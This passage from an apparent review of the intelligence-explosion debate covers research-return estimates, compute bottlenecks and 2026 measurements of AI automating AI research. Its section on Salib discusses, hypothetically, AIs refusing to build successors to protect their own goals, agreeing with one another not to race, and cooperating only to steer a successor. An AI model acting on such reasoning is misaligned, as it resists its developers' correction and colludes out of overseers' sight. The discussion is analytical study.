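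Thorstad also argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than the computing power behind it. He cites a survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil exploration, in which exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains. Ord, discussing similar claims about chess, points out that the result depends on the scale. Elo ratings are logarithmic, so when a player's rating rises steadily, the odds of beating a fixed opponent grow exponentially. Ord's point answers the chess and Go examples but not necessarily the one about weather forecasts. Thorstad can still reasonably ask what supporters mean by an AI that is a thousand times more intelligent, and Ord agrees that there is no accepted way to quantify intelligence.

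### Would an AI build its successor?

An AI that could improve itself might decide not to. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024), the law professor Peter Salib starts from a premise he shares with Yudkowsky, that nobody knows how to give a more capable system the right goals. He argues that if a smarter AI is dangerous to people because its goals may differ from theirs, it is dangerous to the AI that builds it for the same reason.

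Suppose an AI has learned to make paper clips by bending metal. It trains a more capable successor with the same reward, and the successor discovers that casting paper clips is more efficient. The first AI had come to value bending for its own sake, and the second now values casting. From the first AI's point of view, its successor is wasting the world's metal and may destroy its predecessor to get more.

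Passing on the reward is therefore not enough to pass on the goal. Salib cites an experiment in which an AI earned rewards for opening chests with keys. Keys were scarce during training, so it learned to collect every one it found. When researchers moved it to a place with twice as many keys as chests, it still collected all the keys before opening the last chest.

Salib thinks the outcome depends on the order in which AIs gain three abilities: improving themselves, seeing why this is risky, and aligning a successor with their own goals. He expects them to see the risk first, because seeing it takes less skill than cutting-edge research, and to solve alignment last. If so, an AI would become able to improve itself while it still had good reason not to. Salib predicts that progress will then level off for a time near human ability, "at least if AIs have their way". He also thinks AIs could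 agree not to race, and might do so more easily than people do.

Yudkowsky thinks alignment is extremely hard, so he can't simply reply that a clever AI would know how to align its successor. He and Soares say that AIs will probably improve themselves if they can, since being smarter helps with almost any goal. But it helps only if the improved AI keeps that goal. A design that let an AI read and copy its own goals would solve this problem for the AI but not for people, who would then face a much more powerful system with the same bad goals.

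A better reply is that many improvements barely change an AI's goals. It could run on faster chips, use better tools or make more copies of itself. Salib considers some of these and answers that copies may compete if each one cares about its own output, and that an AI building a chip factory would probably attract attention. But a company can simply give its AI more chips. The growth equation also requires only researchers of the same quality who cost less to run, and they would threaten an AI much less than a new kind of mind would.

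People also make most of the decisions. AI companies know that a more capable system could be dangerous to them, and they build it anyway. If a model refused to work on its successor, its developers would probably treat the refusal as a fault and train it away. Even an AI that cared about its own goals might cooperate, because its developers would eventually replace it anyway, and by helping it could try to influence its successor.

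Salib's argument is a good reason to doubt that every capable AI would rush to redesign itself, but only a weak reason to expect recursive self-improvement to stop altogether. On the Lawfare podcast, he concluded only that if AIs see the risk first, the danger from it should be "somewhat lower" than people usually assume.

### Why the length of each round matters

In the growth equation, every tiny gain immediately helps produce the next one. Real AI research moves in steps, because a better model must be finished before it can help design its successor. In August 2026 Ord showed that this difference largely determines whether growth can become infinite.

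He calls the time for one trip around the loop the generation time. If it is always a month, then by any given date the AI has completed a finite number of rounds, each with a finite gain, so its capability is finite however large the gains are. If capability started at 2 and squared itself every month, it would pass 65,000 after four months and four billion after five, but it would never reach infinity.

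Capability can become infinite in a finite time only if it eventually passes every level and the generation times shrink so fast that infinitely many of them add up to a finite total. Generations that take 1 year, then 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on take two years in total, but if they take 1 year, then 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the total grows without limit. If the times shrink fast enough, the gains can be modest, and even adding the same small amount of capability each generation leads to infinity.

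Ord's example comes from *The time scale of artificial intelligence* by the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff (1985). In it, AIs do all the research behind faster computers and run on the computers they design. Whenever computers double in speed, the AIs think twice as fast and finish the next doubling in half the time. If the first doubling takes two years, the next ones take 1 year, 0.5 years, 0.25 years and so on. These times add up to four years, so computer speed becomes infinite at the end of year four.

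Suppose that no doubling can take less than 0.25 years, perhaps because a factory needs that long to produce a new chip. The first four doublings happen as before and take 3.75 years. After that there are four doublings a year, so speed grows sixteenfold each year. When Solomonoff's original version reaches infinity, this version is at 32 times the starting speed. By the end of year six, it is at 8,192 times the starting speed.

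Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can shrink to zero, so he considers infinite growth much harder to achieve than the usual equation implies. When a model includes steps, increasing returns normally produce growth that is faster than exponential but never becomes infinite, which is a rare special case in equations without steps.

His result also makes an explosion harder to recognize in advance. *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* suggests comparing the pace of AI progress with the growth in research spending. If progress continued only because spending kept growing exponentially, that would count against a takeoff. Ord accepts this comparison as evidence but thinks it is limited, because low returns now can become high returns later, and vice versa. An AI's monthly growth could rise from 10% to 20% to 30%, which might look like a path to infinity, and continue in the same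 pattern forever without getting there.

Some measures can even become infinite without anything dramatic happening. METR, an organization that tests advanced AI models, reports a time horizon for each model, which is the length of task the model completes at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes skilled humans. An infinite time horizon would mean perfect reliability on tasks like METR's, but the AI might still be poor at learning from experience or coming up with original ideas.

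### Fast growth that ends

Ord sketches how an intelligence explosion might go if there are limits to both how short generation time can get and how capable AI can become. At first, people do the research and AI capability grows exponentially at a human pace. As AIs take over the work, each generation takes less time and growth accelerates. Once generation time reaches its minimum, growth becomes exponential again, at a rate that may be far faster than before. Finally, the improvements run out and capability levels off.

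Several limits could bring about that last phase. Even a perfect reasoner would have to run experiments to learn some facts. Intelligence may also depend on resources, and our solar system has only one star to supply energy. Long before that limit, AIs could reach the best performance possible with silicon chips or neural networks. Thorstad notes that the best transistors are already only about ten times as wide as an atom. Training data could also run short, especially for skills people seldom write down. The first self-improving AI might also have a weakness that stops it from getting very far.

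No one knows how high any of these ceilings is. They guarantee that growth will end, and they are a good reason not to assume that an explosion would produce a perfect or all-knowing mind. But they don't show that growth would end before AIs overtook people.

In a July 2026 interview with Robert Wiblin, Ord said that recursive self-improvement probably won't set off an intelligence explosion, though he stressed the "probably". His paper ends by warning that AI research could become dangerously fast even if the growth curve kept the same shape. If AI made research ten times faster, developers would have about five weeks for safety work that now gets a year, unless the safety work sped up as well. *Preparing for the intelligence explosion* predicts roughly a century of technological progress in a decade once AIs can largely replace human researchers, even without a feedback loop in software.

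In the modified Solomonoff example, capability grows sixteenfold a year. At that rate, a company that spent three months testing its newest model would have one twice as capable by the time it finished, and a government that took two years to pass a law would be regulating systems 256 times as capable as those it had started with. These multiples can't be read as multiples of intelligence, and real growth might be much slower, but the example shows that finite growth could still be too fast for most institutions to keep up with.

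Yudkowsky's foom remains possible in its slower form. If training runs last months, an AI couldn't go through many rounds of self-improvement in a few days. It could still go through several in a year, and Ord's result doesn't limit how much it gains in each. Thorstad replies that anyone who predicts disaster without an explosion has to explain how the AI would defeat rivals and governments that had time to react. That time depends largely on the generation time, and Ord suggests that governments could require the leading AI companies to report their generation times.

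## Estimates of research returns and the need for computing power

A company's AI researchers have to share its chips for their experiments, no matter how many of them it runs. Whether this compute bottleneck would stop an intelligence explosion depends on how well extra researchers can make up for a lack of compute, and on how much progress extra research brings. Economists have tried to estimate both.

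### Ten times the researchers, no extra chips

The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another. If compute becomes 1% cheaper relative to wages and a company responds by using 2% more compute per researcher, the elasticity is 2. Economists call the inputs substitutes if the elasticity is above 1 and complements if it is below 1.

Suppose a laboratory gets ten times as many researchers but no extra chips. If the elasticity is high, the newcomers can get more out of each experiment by designing it carefully and dropping weak ideas early. If it is low, most of them wait for chips. The table applies the standard formula, assuming that researchers and compute matter equally at the start.

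| Elasticity | Research effort with 10 times the researchers | With 1,000 times the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.3 times | 266 times |
| 1 | 3.2 times | 32 times |
| 0.5 | 1.8 times | 2 times |
| 0 | No change | No change |

If the elasticity of substitution between researchers and computing power is below 1, a fixed supply of computing power limits how fast software can progress, however many researchers there are. That limit can still be high. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, by Tom Davidson of Forethought, works through an example with an elasticity of about 0.83. An unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would then speed up software progress about thirtyfold, so a year's progress would take 12 days.

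### Four companies and two answers

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the elasticity from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. For each of 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, they estimated staff numbers, the average wage, the rental price of chips and the compute used for research. They then checked how the ratio of compute to staff changed as compute became cheaper relative to wages.

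With raw compute as the input, the estimated elasticity was 2.58, which means researchers could easily replace compute. A second estimate instead used the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest models, and the result was −0.10. An elasticity can't be negative, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would make extra researchers useless without extra experiments.

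The two answers differ because the price of compute and the price of an experiment moved in opposite directions. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and companies bought so much more of it that its share of their spending rose, as it would if compute and researchers were substitutes. But the largest models grew so quickly that the price of an experiment near their size rose relative to wages. Companies spent a growing share of their money on experiments anyway, which suggests they couldn't use researchers instead.

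In Whitfill and Wu's model, an elasticity below 1 rules out a software-only explosion unless ideas get easier to find as algorithms improve. If ideas did get easier to find, even a fixed number of human researchers could cause such an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

Both estimates are uncertain. Whitfill and Wu's only figure for research compute came from a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on it as on training in 2024, and they applied this ratio to every company in every year. This in effect assumes that the number of frontier experiments never changed, and they admit that the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result. The first estimate fell below the threshold, to 0.89, when they calculated the price of compute differently.

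A separate reason to doubt that raw compute and researchers are strong complements is that AI companies have increased their compute much faster than their staff and still want more of both. If each researcher could use only a fixed amount of compute, most of the new chips would be idle. This doesn't count against the second version, though, because experiments have grown along with the supply of chips.

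### Returns to research

Even with unlimited compute, an intelligence explosion requires high enough returns to research. These returns, λ/β in Jones's equation, are the number of times software efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles. If they exceed 1, an AI workforce on fixed compute keeps speeding up its own progress.

Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, estimated these returns for five kinds of software.

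| Software | Central estimate | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | About 0.6 to 1.1 |
| Computer vision | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) | 1.6 | 0.5 to 3.7 |
| Solvers for logic problems | 3.5 | 1.3 to 6.9 |
| Linear programming (a method of optimization) | 1.1 | 0.2 to 3.1 |

The chess data are by far the best. Developers of Stockfish, a free chess program, record how much each change improves its rating, and the researchers converted these gains into equivalent amounts of compute. They measured effort by the number of tests that developers ran. For the other four fields, they had only an average rate of progress over several years and the number of people publishing papers. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, a summary by the research institute where they worked, therefore gives chess the most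 weight and calls the overall evidence inconclusive. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, agrees but says developers should prepare for the possibility. Larger models still need a specific value for the returns, and *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation affects the economy, uses 1.25.

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson are more confident. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), they conclude that the returns are probably above 1. They also show that software could improve quickly even if the returns were below 1. Suppose AI takes over all the research, the first doubling takes a month and the returns are 0.7. The next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so progress slows down, but software still becomes about thirty times better in under a year.

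All these estimates favour the optimists, because compute was growing throughout the period they cover and some of the progress they attribute to researchers may have depended on having more chips. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill try to correct for this. From OpenAI's budget, they estimate that about two-thirds of research spending goes on compute. If the elasticity of substitution is 1 and spending reflects what each input contributes, doubling the researchers alone has only a third of the effect of doubling both researchers and compute. This correction cuts their estimates for vision, reinforcement learning and language models to a third of their previous values, all below 1.

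The correction is large, but the data behind it also have errors that bias the estimate in the opposite direction. A count of papers on language leaves out ideas borrowed from other fields, such as residual connections, which came from computer vision. A count of company staff leaves out academics. Academic research has probably grown more slowly than company research, so including it would lower the measured growth in effort and raise the estimated returns.

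### How fast algorithms improve

Any estimate of research returns requires a figure for how fast algorithms have improved. Researchers usually measure this by how much less compute is needed to reach a given level of performance. If reaching the same performance takes a third of the compute it took a year earlier, algorithms have improved threefold.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, collect estimates of progress that range from 1.5 to 10 times a year. The researchers who estimated 1.5 for pretraining small models found 2.5 for the largest ones. A widely used 2024 estimate for pretraining is about 3. The estimate of 10, from Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, covers every stage of development, including the training that follows pretraining. Another estimate with the same coverage is only 3.5.

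The estimates vary partly because they cover different things and partly because nobody observes algorithmic progress directly. Researchers estimate how much models have improved, subtract what extra compute would explain, and attribute the rest to algorithms. That remainder also includes the effect of better training data and any error in the compute figures, which have been uncertain for most leading models since 2024. The gains also depend on scale, since some methods help large models much more than small ones.

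The range matters a great deal for the argument about foom. If research effort has tripled each year, a 1.5-fold yearly improvement in algorithms implies returns of about 0.4, while a tenfold improvement implies about 2.1.

### Measuring the loop

Cunningham and colleagues combine these quantities into one test. Better algorithms make AI more capable, more capable AI adds to research effort, and research effort produces better algorithms. The test is whether the strengths of these three links, multiplied together, exceed 1. If they do, AI progress can keep accelerating even if staff and compute don't grow.

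They use returns of 1 for the link from research to algorithms because they estimate that both research effort and algorithmic efficiency have roughly tripled each year. For the link from algorithms to capability, they use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score using the method from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). Judging by past models, algorithms must become about 15% more efficient to raise the score by one point. The loop can therefore sustain an acceleration only if each point also adds at least 15% to research effort.

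There is almost no data on this third link. As a rough check, Cunningham and colleagues compare two Anthropic models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet from February 2025 and the later Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. They assume that AI gave engineers no clear benefit at the start of the period, and use Anthropic staff's estimate that it later made them four times as productive. That works out to a 9% productivity gain per point. They say the fourfold figure is very likely too high, so the loop appears too weak to sustain an acceleration for now.

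They also think it is getting stronger, because recent models have helped researchers far more than early ones did. An average over 16 points does not show this. If the whole fourfold gain had come from the last eight points, each would have added about 19%, which is above the threshold.

The threshold is at least as uncertain as the 9%. If algorithms improved tenfold a year instead of threefold and nothing else in the calculation changed, the threshold would fall to about 7%, and the loop would already be strong enough. At 1.5 times a year, it would rise to about 42%. It may be wrong to combine the tenfold figure with the older figures for research effort, which has probably grown faster since AI coding tools spread. Still, the result clearly depends on which published estimate is used. Two of the paper's authors, in a note for METR (2026), call the calibration "very loose" and say they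 cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

This is weak evidence that the loop has already taken off. It also does little to show that an explosion is impossible, because models only somewhat more helpful for research than today's could make the loop strong enough to cause one.

### Ways round the bottleneck

Researchers can often test an idea on a small model and predict how it will work on a large one. If tests at a thousandth of full size were reliable, a laboratory could run a thousand of them with the computing power needed for one full-size test. Whitfill and Wu point out that a fixed advantage like this doesn't change the conditions for an explosion, because it speeds up research only once. To escape the computing bottleneck, the AIs would have to keep getting better at predicting from small tests.

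Evidence that algorithms have improved faster for large models counts against this reply, since small tests could miss the most valuable ideas. But companies may have found methods that suit large models because they kept getting more chips. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that an AI with a fixed supply of chips would look for methods that work in small training runs, as academic laboratories already do.

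AIs might also choose experiments better than people do, but so far they seem to run out of good ideas sooner. In a METR study that Cunningham and colleagues describe, AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. They found some improvements cheaply, but progress nearly stopped after a few thousand dollars per attempt, while human contributors kept finding improvements at roughly $2,500 per 1% gain in speed. More capable agents may keep making progress for longer.

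Better software can also free up chips. If AIs can run on half the compute, the other half can go to experiments. Some of these savings are limited, though, because a program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double its speed by using the rest.

The supply of chips isn't fixed either. The world's AI computing capacity has been growing by a factor of about 3.3 a year, and AI companies can spend their revenue on more chips. Cunningham and colleagues show that this economic loop could sustain an acceleration even if the software loop alone couldn't. But data centres need electricity, money and permission to build, and local opposition stopped at least 20 American projects in the first three months of 2026. This growth would take years, so it fits a gradual takeoff better than the sudden one Yudkowsky describes.

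An input other than compute might limit progress. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) presents a model in which progress also depends on how quickly AI takes over the research tasks that only people can do now.

### The missing data

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) shows that AI progress can be rapid without feeding on itself, and that a self-improvement loop can become self-amplifying before anyone sees progress accelerate. Determining whether the loop is self-amplifying therefore requires measuring the links within it, not just the pace of progress.

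AI companies already have much of the necessary information, including how much they spend on researchers, experiments and running AI for research, and how much compute they used to train their recent models. Outsiders disagree even about basic figures. Whitfill and Wu assumed that OpenAI used three times as much compute for training as for research in 2024, while Epoch AI estimated that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute that year went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs.

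Experiments could narrow the range further. Ho and Whitfill propose giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how much they discover. They would also test the same algorithms at several scales and separate out the gains that come from better data. Cunningham and colleagues would like a trial to measure how much a more capable model adds to researchers' output. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both. The most informative tests would have to run at the scale of the largest models, which only a few companies can afford.

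## Measurements of AI doing AI research

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began publishing figures on how much of their research AI now does. Most of these count activity, such as lines of code or hours worked by agents (AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks). For Yudkowsky's argument, it matters more whether each improvement in AI brings the next one sooner. Few measurements address this directly, and the most informative is from November 2026.

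### Code and automation at Anthropic

Claude, Anthropic's AI model, wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. That figure counts only the lines that the company could trace to Claude. The true share may be higher, because the tracing has gaps and people didn't write all of the remaining lines by hand. Anthropic's leaders have claimed 90% or more, but their figure includes scripts and experimental code. An outside researcher doubted an earlier version of that claim in Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*.

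People can still be closely involved when AI writes most of the code. At Google, AI writes over 75% of production code, but only 11.9% of code changes involve very little human interaction, according to Huxiu's *递归自我改进* (2026), a Chinese review of work on self-improving AI.

The typical Anthropic engineer was adding eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality. In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 of its research staff. Their median estimate was that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview, then its newest model, as they would have without AI. Cunningham and colleagues used a fourfold estimate of this kind to calculate the strength of the research loop.

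Anthropic expects the true gain to be somewhat lower than fourfold. METR (2026) had stronger doubts about a survey in an earlier Anthropic report. It thought the survey provided little evidence because of its sample size, its framing and the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers to such questions. But METR also criticized Anthropic for overlooking that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it.

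In September 2026 Anthropic introduced an index of how much of its research and development Claude does. The index uses a scale devised by Epoch AI that runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy (Mint, *AI's role in building AI surging?*). One step below full autonomy, the AI "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Using Slack messages and other internal records, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Claude did not work fully autonomously in any area Anthropic measured.

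Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges that letting AI systems rate AI's work is risky and that companies have no standard method. Even if the ratings are accurate, the index measures who does the work, not how long it takes. If Claude took over a quarter of the tasks and did them no faster than people had, the index would still rise to about 25%.

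### Tests with a fixed goal

Anthropic can measure speed more directly by giving each new model the same task. The model receives code that trains a small AI and has to make the code run as fast as possible without failing any checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

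This is good evidence that the models have become much better at this kind of work, but it doesn't mean Anthropic can train Claude 52 times as fast. The gain depends on how inefficient the starting code is, and Anthropic's engineers have already spent years removing inefficiencies from the code they use for large models.

Agents have also done well on research problems that have a clear score. In one Anthropic experiment, agents looked for ways a weaker model could supervise a stronger one. They were scored on how much they closed the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. Claude-based agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined working time and about $18,000 of computing. The agents designed every experiment, but people chose the problem and the scoring. The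 agents' method did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

In a later study of alignment failures, Anthropic reports that its automated researcher closed an average of 85% of the gap to a perfect score, compared with 20% for the methods of six experienced safety researchers. The human average was measured on the same benchmarks that the methods were trained against, so it doesn't show how well they would work elsewhere.

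Choosing the next step in a research project is harder to score. Anthropic collected 129 moments at which one of its researchers had chosen badly, showed Claude the work up to that point and asked what to do next. A second copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, compared the suggestion with the researcher's choice. The best model of November 2025 won 51% of these comparisons, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026. But these were all moments when the researcher's choice was poor, and the models won only about 20% of the time in another 127 cases where it was already strong.

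### OpenAI's research intern

The main claim of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) is that the company now has an automated "research intern". OpenAI defines this as a system that can do clearly specified research work under human direction, including some tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, OpenAI's research staff were running 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work.

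Over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the agents' successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning. OpenAI's researchers were each running more experiments than before, but the company also had far more chips, so the agents can't account for all of the increase.

In November OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report gave the estimated share of tasks that agents completed on their own.

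| Tasks | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours of human work | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours of human work | 13% | 35% |

The average combines very different success rates, such as 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing code for the systems that run finished models. OpenAI warned that researchers may also have changed which tasks they give the agents, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial* (2026). The table overstates the improvement if researchers learned to pick tasks that suit the agents, and understates it if they began handing over harder ones.

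OpenAI also asked its researchers where the main ideas behind recent models came from. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September, the pretraining researchers credited all of these ideas to people. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One credited Codex with key insights, and another said his idea worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring still credited every idea to people.

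In another question in the November report, OpenAI asked research staff what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. If 60 people with agents are as good as 100 without them, the agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive. In answer to a separate question, the staff said they would give up 30% of their team's computing power. The questions were hypothetical, so the estimate is rough, but 1.7 is well below the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported.

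### Measurements from outside

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., July 2026) tested agents on the research questions of two papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both of the agents' papers. Two cases are too few to estimate a failure rate, and authors may judge a rival answer to their own question harshly. Still, the result fits the companies' own data, in which agents are much better at carrying out research than at deciding what research is worth doing.

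Academic work on AIs that modify themselves has also produced limited results. In one experiment that Huxiu describes, a model with 27 billion weights edited them directly. It improved for eight rounds in a row and gained 6.6 percentage points on mathematics problems it hadn't seen. Smaller models gained nothing from the same method or got worse. The experiment is closer to the self-rewriting AI Yudkowsky imagined in 2008 than anything in the companies' figures, but the gain was small. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Wen, 2026) reviewed the published studies and found that some systems can keep useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at producing further ones. None of the studies demonstrated self-improvement that reliably accelerates.

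METR's time horizons are the best-known outside measure of progress. In March 2024, Claude Opus 3 could complete tasks that take people about four minutes, with a 50% success rate. Two years later, Claude Opus 4.6 could complete 12-hour tasks at the same rate. Anthropic estimates that the time horizon has recently doubled about every four months, compared with every seven months in the earlier trend.

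To estimate a model's horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, METR needs enough tasks that the model fails, and it is running out of them. It could say only that Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours, near the limit of what it could measure without new tasks. With its present tasks, METR could hardly distinguish a newer model with a 30-hour horizon from one with a 100-hour horizon. The chart therefore can't show whether progress has sped up again since early 2026, when AI took over much more of the research.

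The Epoch Capabilities Index draws on more than one set of tasks. The best score began to rise faster in April 2024 and has risen steadily since. AI research agents can't explain much of that speed-up, since Claude was still writing only a few per cent of Anthropic's code almost a year later. iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) gives Epoch's estimate as 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's internal version of the index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, about 17% faster.

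### Why more code can leave progress almost unchanged

Suppose a research project takes 100 days. AI then learns to write code ten times as fast as people, but it writes so much that people need twice as long to review it. Later, AI also learns to review code and choose experiments.

| Days spent on | People only | AI writes the code | AI also reviews and chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 30 | 3 | 3 |
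| Reviewing code | 10 | 20 | 2 |
| Choosing and interpreting experiments | 20 | 20 | 2 |
| Waiting for experiments to run | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Total | 100 | 83 | 47 |

In the middle column, AI writes all of the code, but the project runs only 1.2 times as fast. Anthropic has already run into this problem. As Claude produced more code, human code review became a new bottleneck. OpenAI likewise expects overall progress to be slower than its activity figures suggest.

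The small gain so far shouldn't be too reassuring, as the last column shows. Once AI takes over the remaining human work, the project runs about 2.1 times as fast. A chart of AI's share of the code would miss this larger gain, because AI was already writing all the code. After that, the compute bottleneck keeps the project from taking less than 40 days.

### Has progress sped up?

In September 2026, Anthropic said in the system card (technical report) for Claude Opus 5.5 that it had found no sustained doubling of progress due to AI. That month, the technology writer Ramez Naam reviewed the wider evidence in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* and argued that AI had become more capable but the rate of progress had not increased. Epoch's index supports this reading well, because the best score kept rising at about the same pace while AI went from writing a small part of the code to writing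 most of it.

Amodei and others think that AI building AI has already sped up progress. Anthropic argues that most progress comes from trying many small changes and fixing what breaks. It says AI is now good at this, so AI can speed up research without brilliant ideas.

The strongest evidence for Amodei's side came two months after Naam's article. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic, with access to confidential research, staff interviews and data from unreleased models. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR estimated that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration, but called this figure uncertain. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and found no convincing evidence that a major bottleneck would slow progress over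 the next year.

METR's estimate is compatible with the system card. If AI caused 80% of an increase from 1 to 1.9, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7, less than double. METR also found that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important stages of training.

There is good reason to be cautious about the study. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, points out that Anthropic commissioned it and then redacted what METR considered its most useful evidence. The study also appeared about two weeks before Anthropic's planned stock-market listing, when the company had an obvious interest in appearing to make fast progress. But METR had publicly rejected Anthropic's reasoning in May, so Anthropic could not rely on it for praise. The redactions are the more serious problem because outsiders can't check how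 METR separated AI's contribution from those of new staff and extra chips for experiments.

METR and Naam could both be right, because METR studied one company and Epoch's index tracks the best model from any company. Suppose the leader gains 14 points in a year and a company that started 10 points behind catches up. The second company has gained 24 points, about 1.7 times as many as the leader, while the best score has risen at its usual rate. Epoch's data may also lag, because METR saw models that nobody outside Anthropic could test.

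AI may have contributed even if the rate of progress has stayed steady, because progress might have slowed without it if good ideas are getting harder to find. On present evidence, AI has probably made research at Anthropic considerably faster, but the industry as a whole shows at most a modest acceleration.

### Announcements

Company leaders have made much stronger claims than these measurements support. According to Common Dreams, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in November 2026 that "superintelligence is arriving" and that coming models could automate AI research and improve themselves beyond human abilities. Google's co-founder Sergey Brin had said in October that the company was "starting to get onto that RSI treadmill", meaning recursive self-improvement. Two weeks after Brin's remark, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors that he expected self-improvement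 to speed up the company's work further over the next year. Brin's and Pichai's remarks appear in *2027*, a newsletter post by therandomarchivist.

These people see data that outsiders don't, so their statements are some evidence. But none of them published a measurement with the claim, and a forecast of faster progress can attract investors as well as warn the public. Self-interest is a less convincing explanation when a leader also asks for restrictions. Kahn reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (2026) that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, described the dangers of accelerating research and called for mandatory safety rules. His call is evidence that he is worried, but not of how fast the research is accelerating.

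### What would count as evidence of foom

Yudkowsky's theory concerns the returns on cognitive reinvestment, so the most relevant evidence would be a series of models that each speed up research more than the last. If METR repeated its study a year later and found Anthropic's models improving at the same rate as in 2026, the earlier speed-up would look like a one-off benefit from better tools. If the rate had doubled again without faster growth in chips or staff, that would be a strong sign that AI was accelerating its own improvement.

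Foom would also require the time between models to fall from months to weeks or days, without each model's improvement over the last shrinking in proportion. One company would have to pull far ahead of the others, so a speed-up shared by all the leading companies wouldn't count as foom.

If the rate of progress stayed level as AI took over the last parts of research, including the choice of experiments, that would be evidence against foom. The steady rate so far is only weak evidence, because people still choose most of the experiments. A slowdown would also be hard to interpret if companies had caused it by pausing. OpenAI stopped some of its training for two weeks in the summer of 2026, and when it later restricted work on Astra, researchers moved most of the freed chips to other models. Interpreting the next year's capability scores will require knowing what the companies chose not to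 train.

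## Theoretical limits on what intelligence can achieve

Even if AI speeds up its own progress, we can't infer from the pace what the resulting system could do. Critics use "godlike AI" to mean a superintelligence that can supposedly achieve almost anything physics allows, quickly and without trial and error. They doubt that intelligence can give a system this kind of power. Even a brilliant mind would face slow experiments, unpredictable events and problems that no computer can solve.

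### One quantity or many abilities

The Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker thinks the doom scenarios start from a mistake about intelligence. His *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (Pinker, 2026) turned down the blogger's challenge to a public debate. In a passage that Alexander quotes in his reply, Pinker objects to treating intelligence as a quantity of power that runs from animals through dull and clever people to an all-knowing machine. He thinks any intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly. Hollis Robbins (2026) puts the objection as the question "Smarter at what?" in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, a satire on the exchange.

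*Intelligence Is Not a Quantity* similarly criticizes a claim by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. By this formula, every tenfold increase in resources adds the same amount of intelligence. But that is meaningful only if intelligence has a scale with equal steps, and nobody has shown that it does. Test scores don't provide such a scale, because the gaps between the same three models can be very different on an easy test and a hard one.

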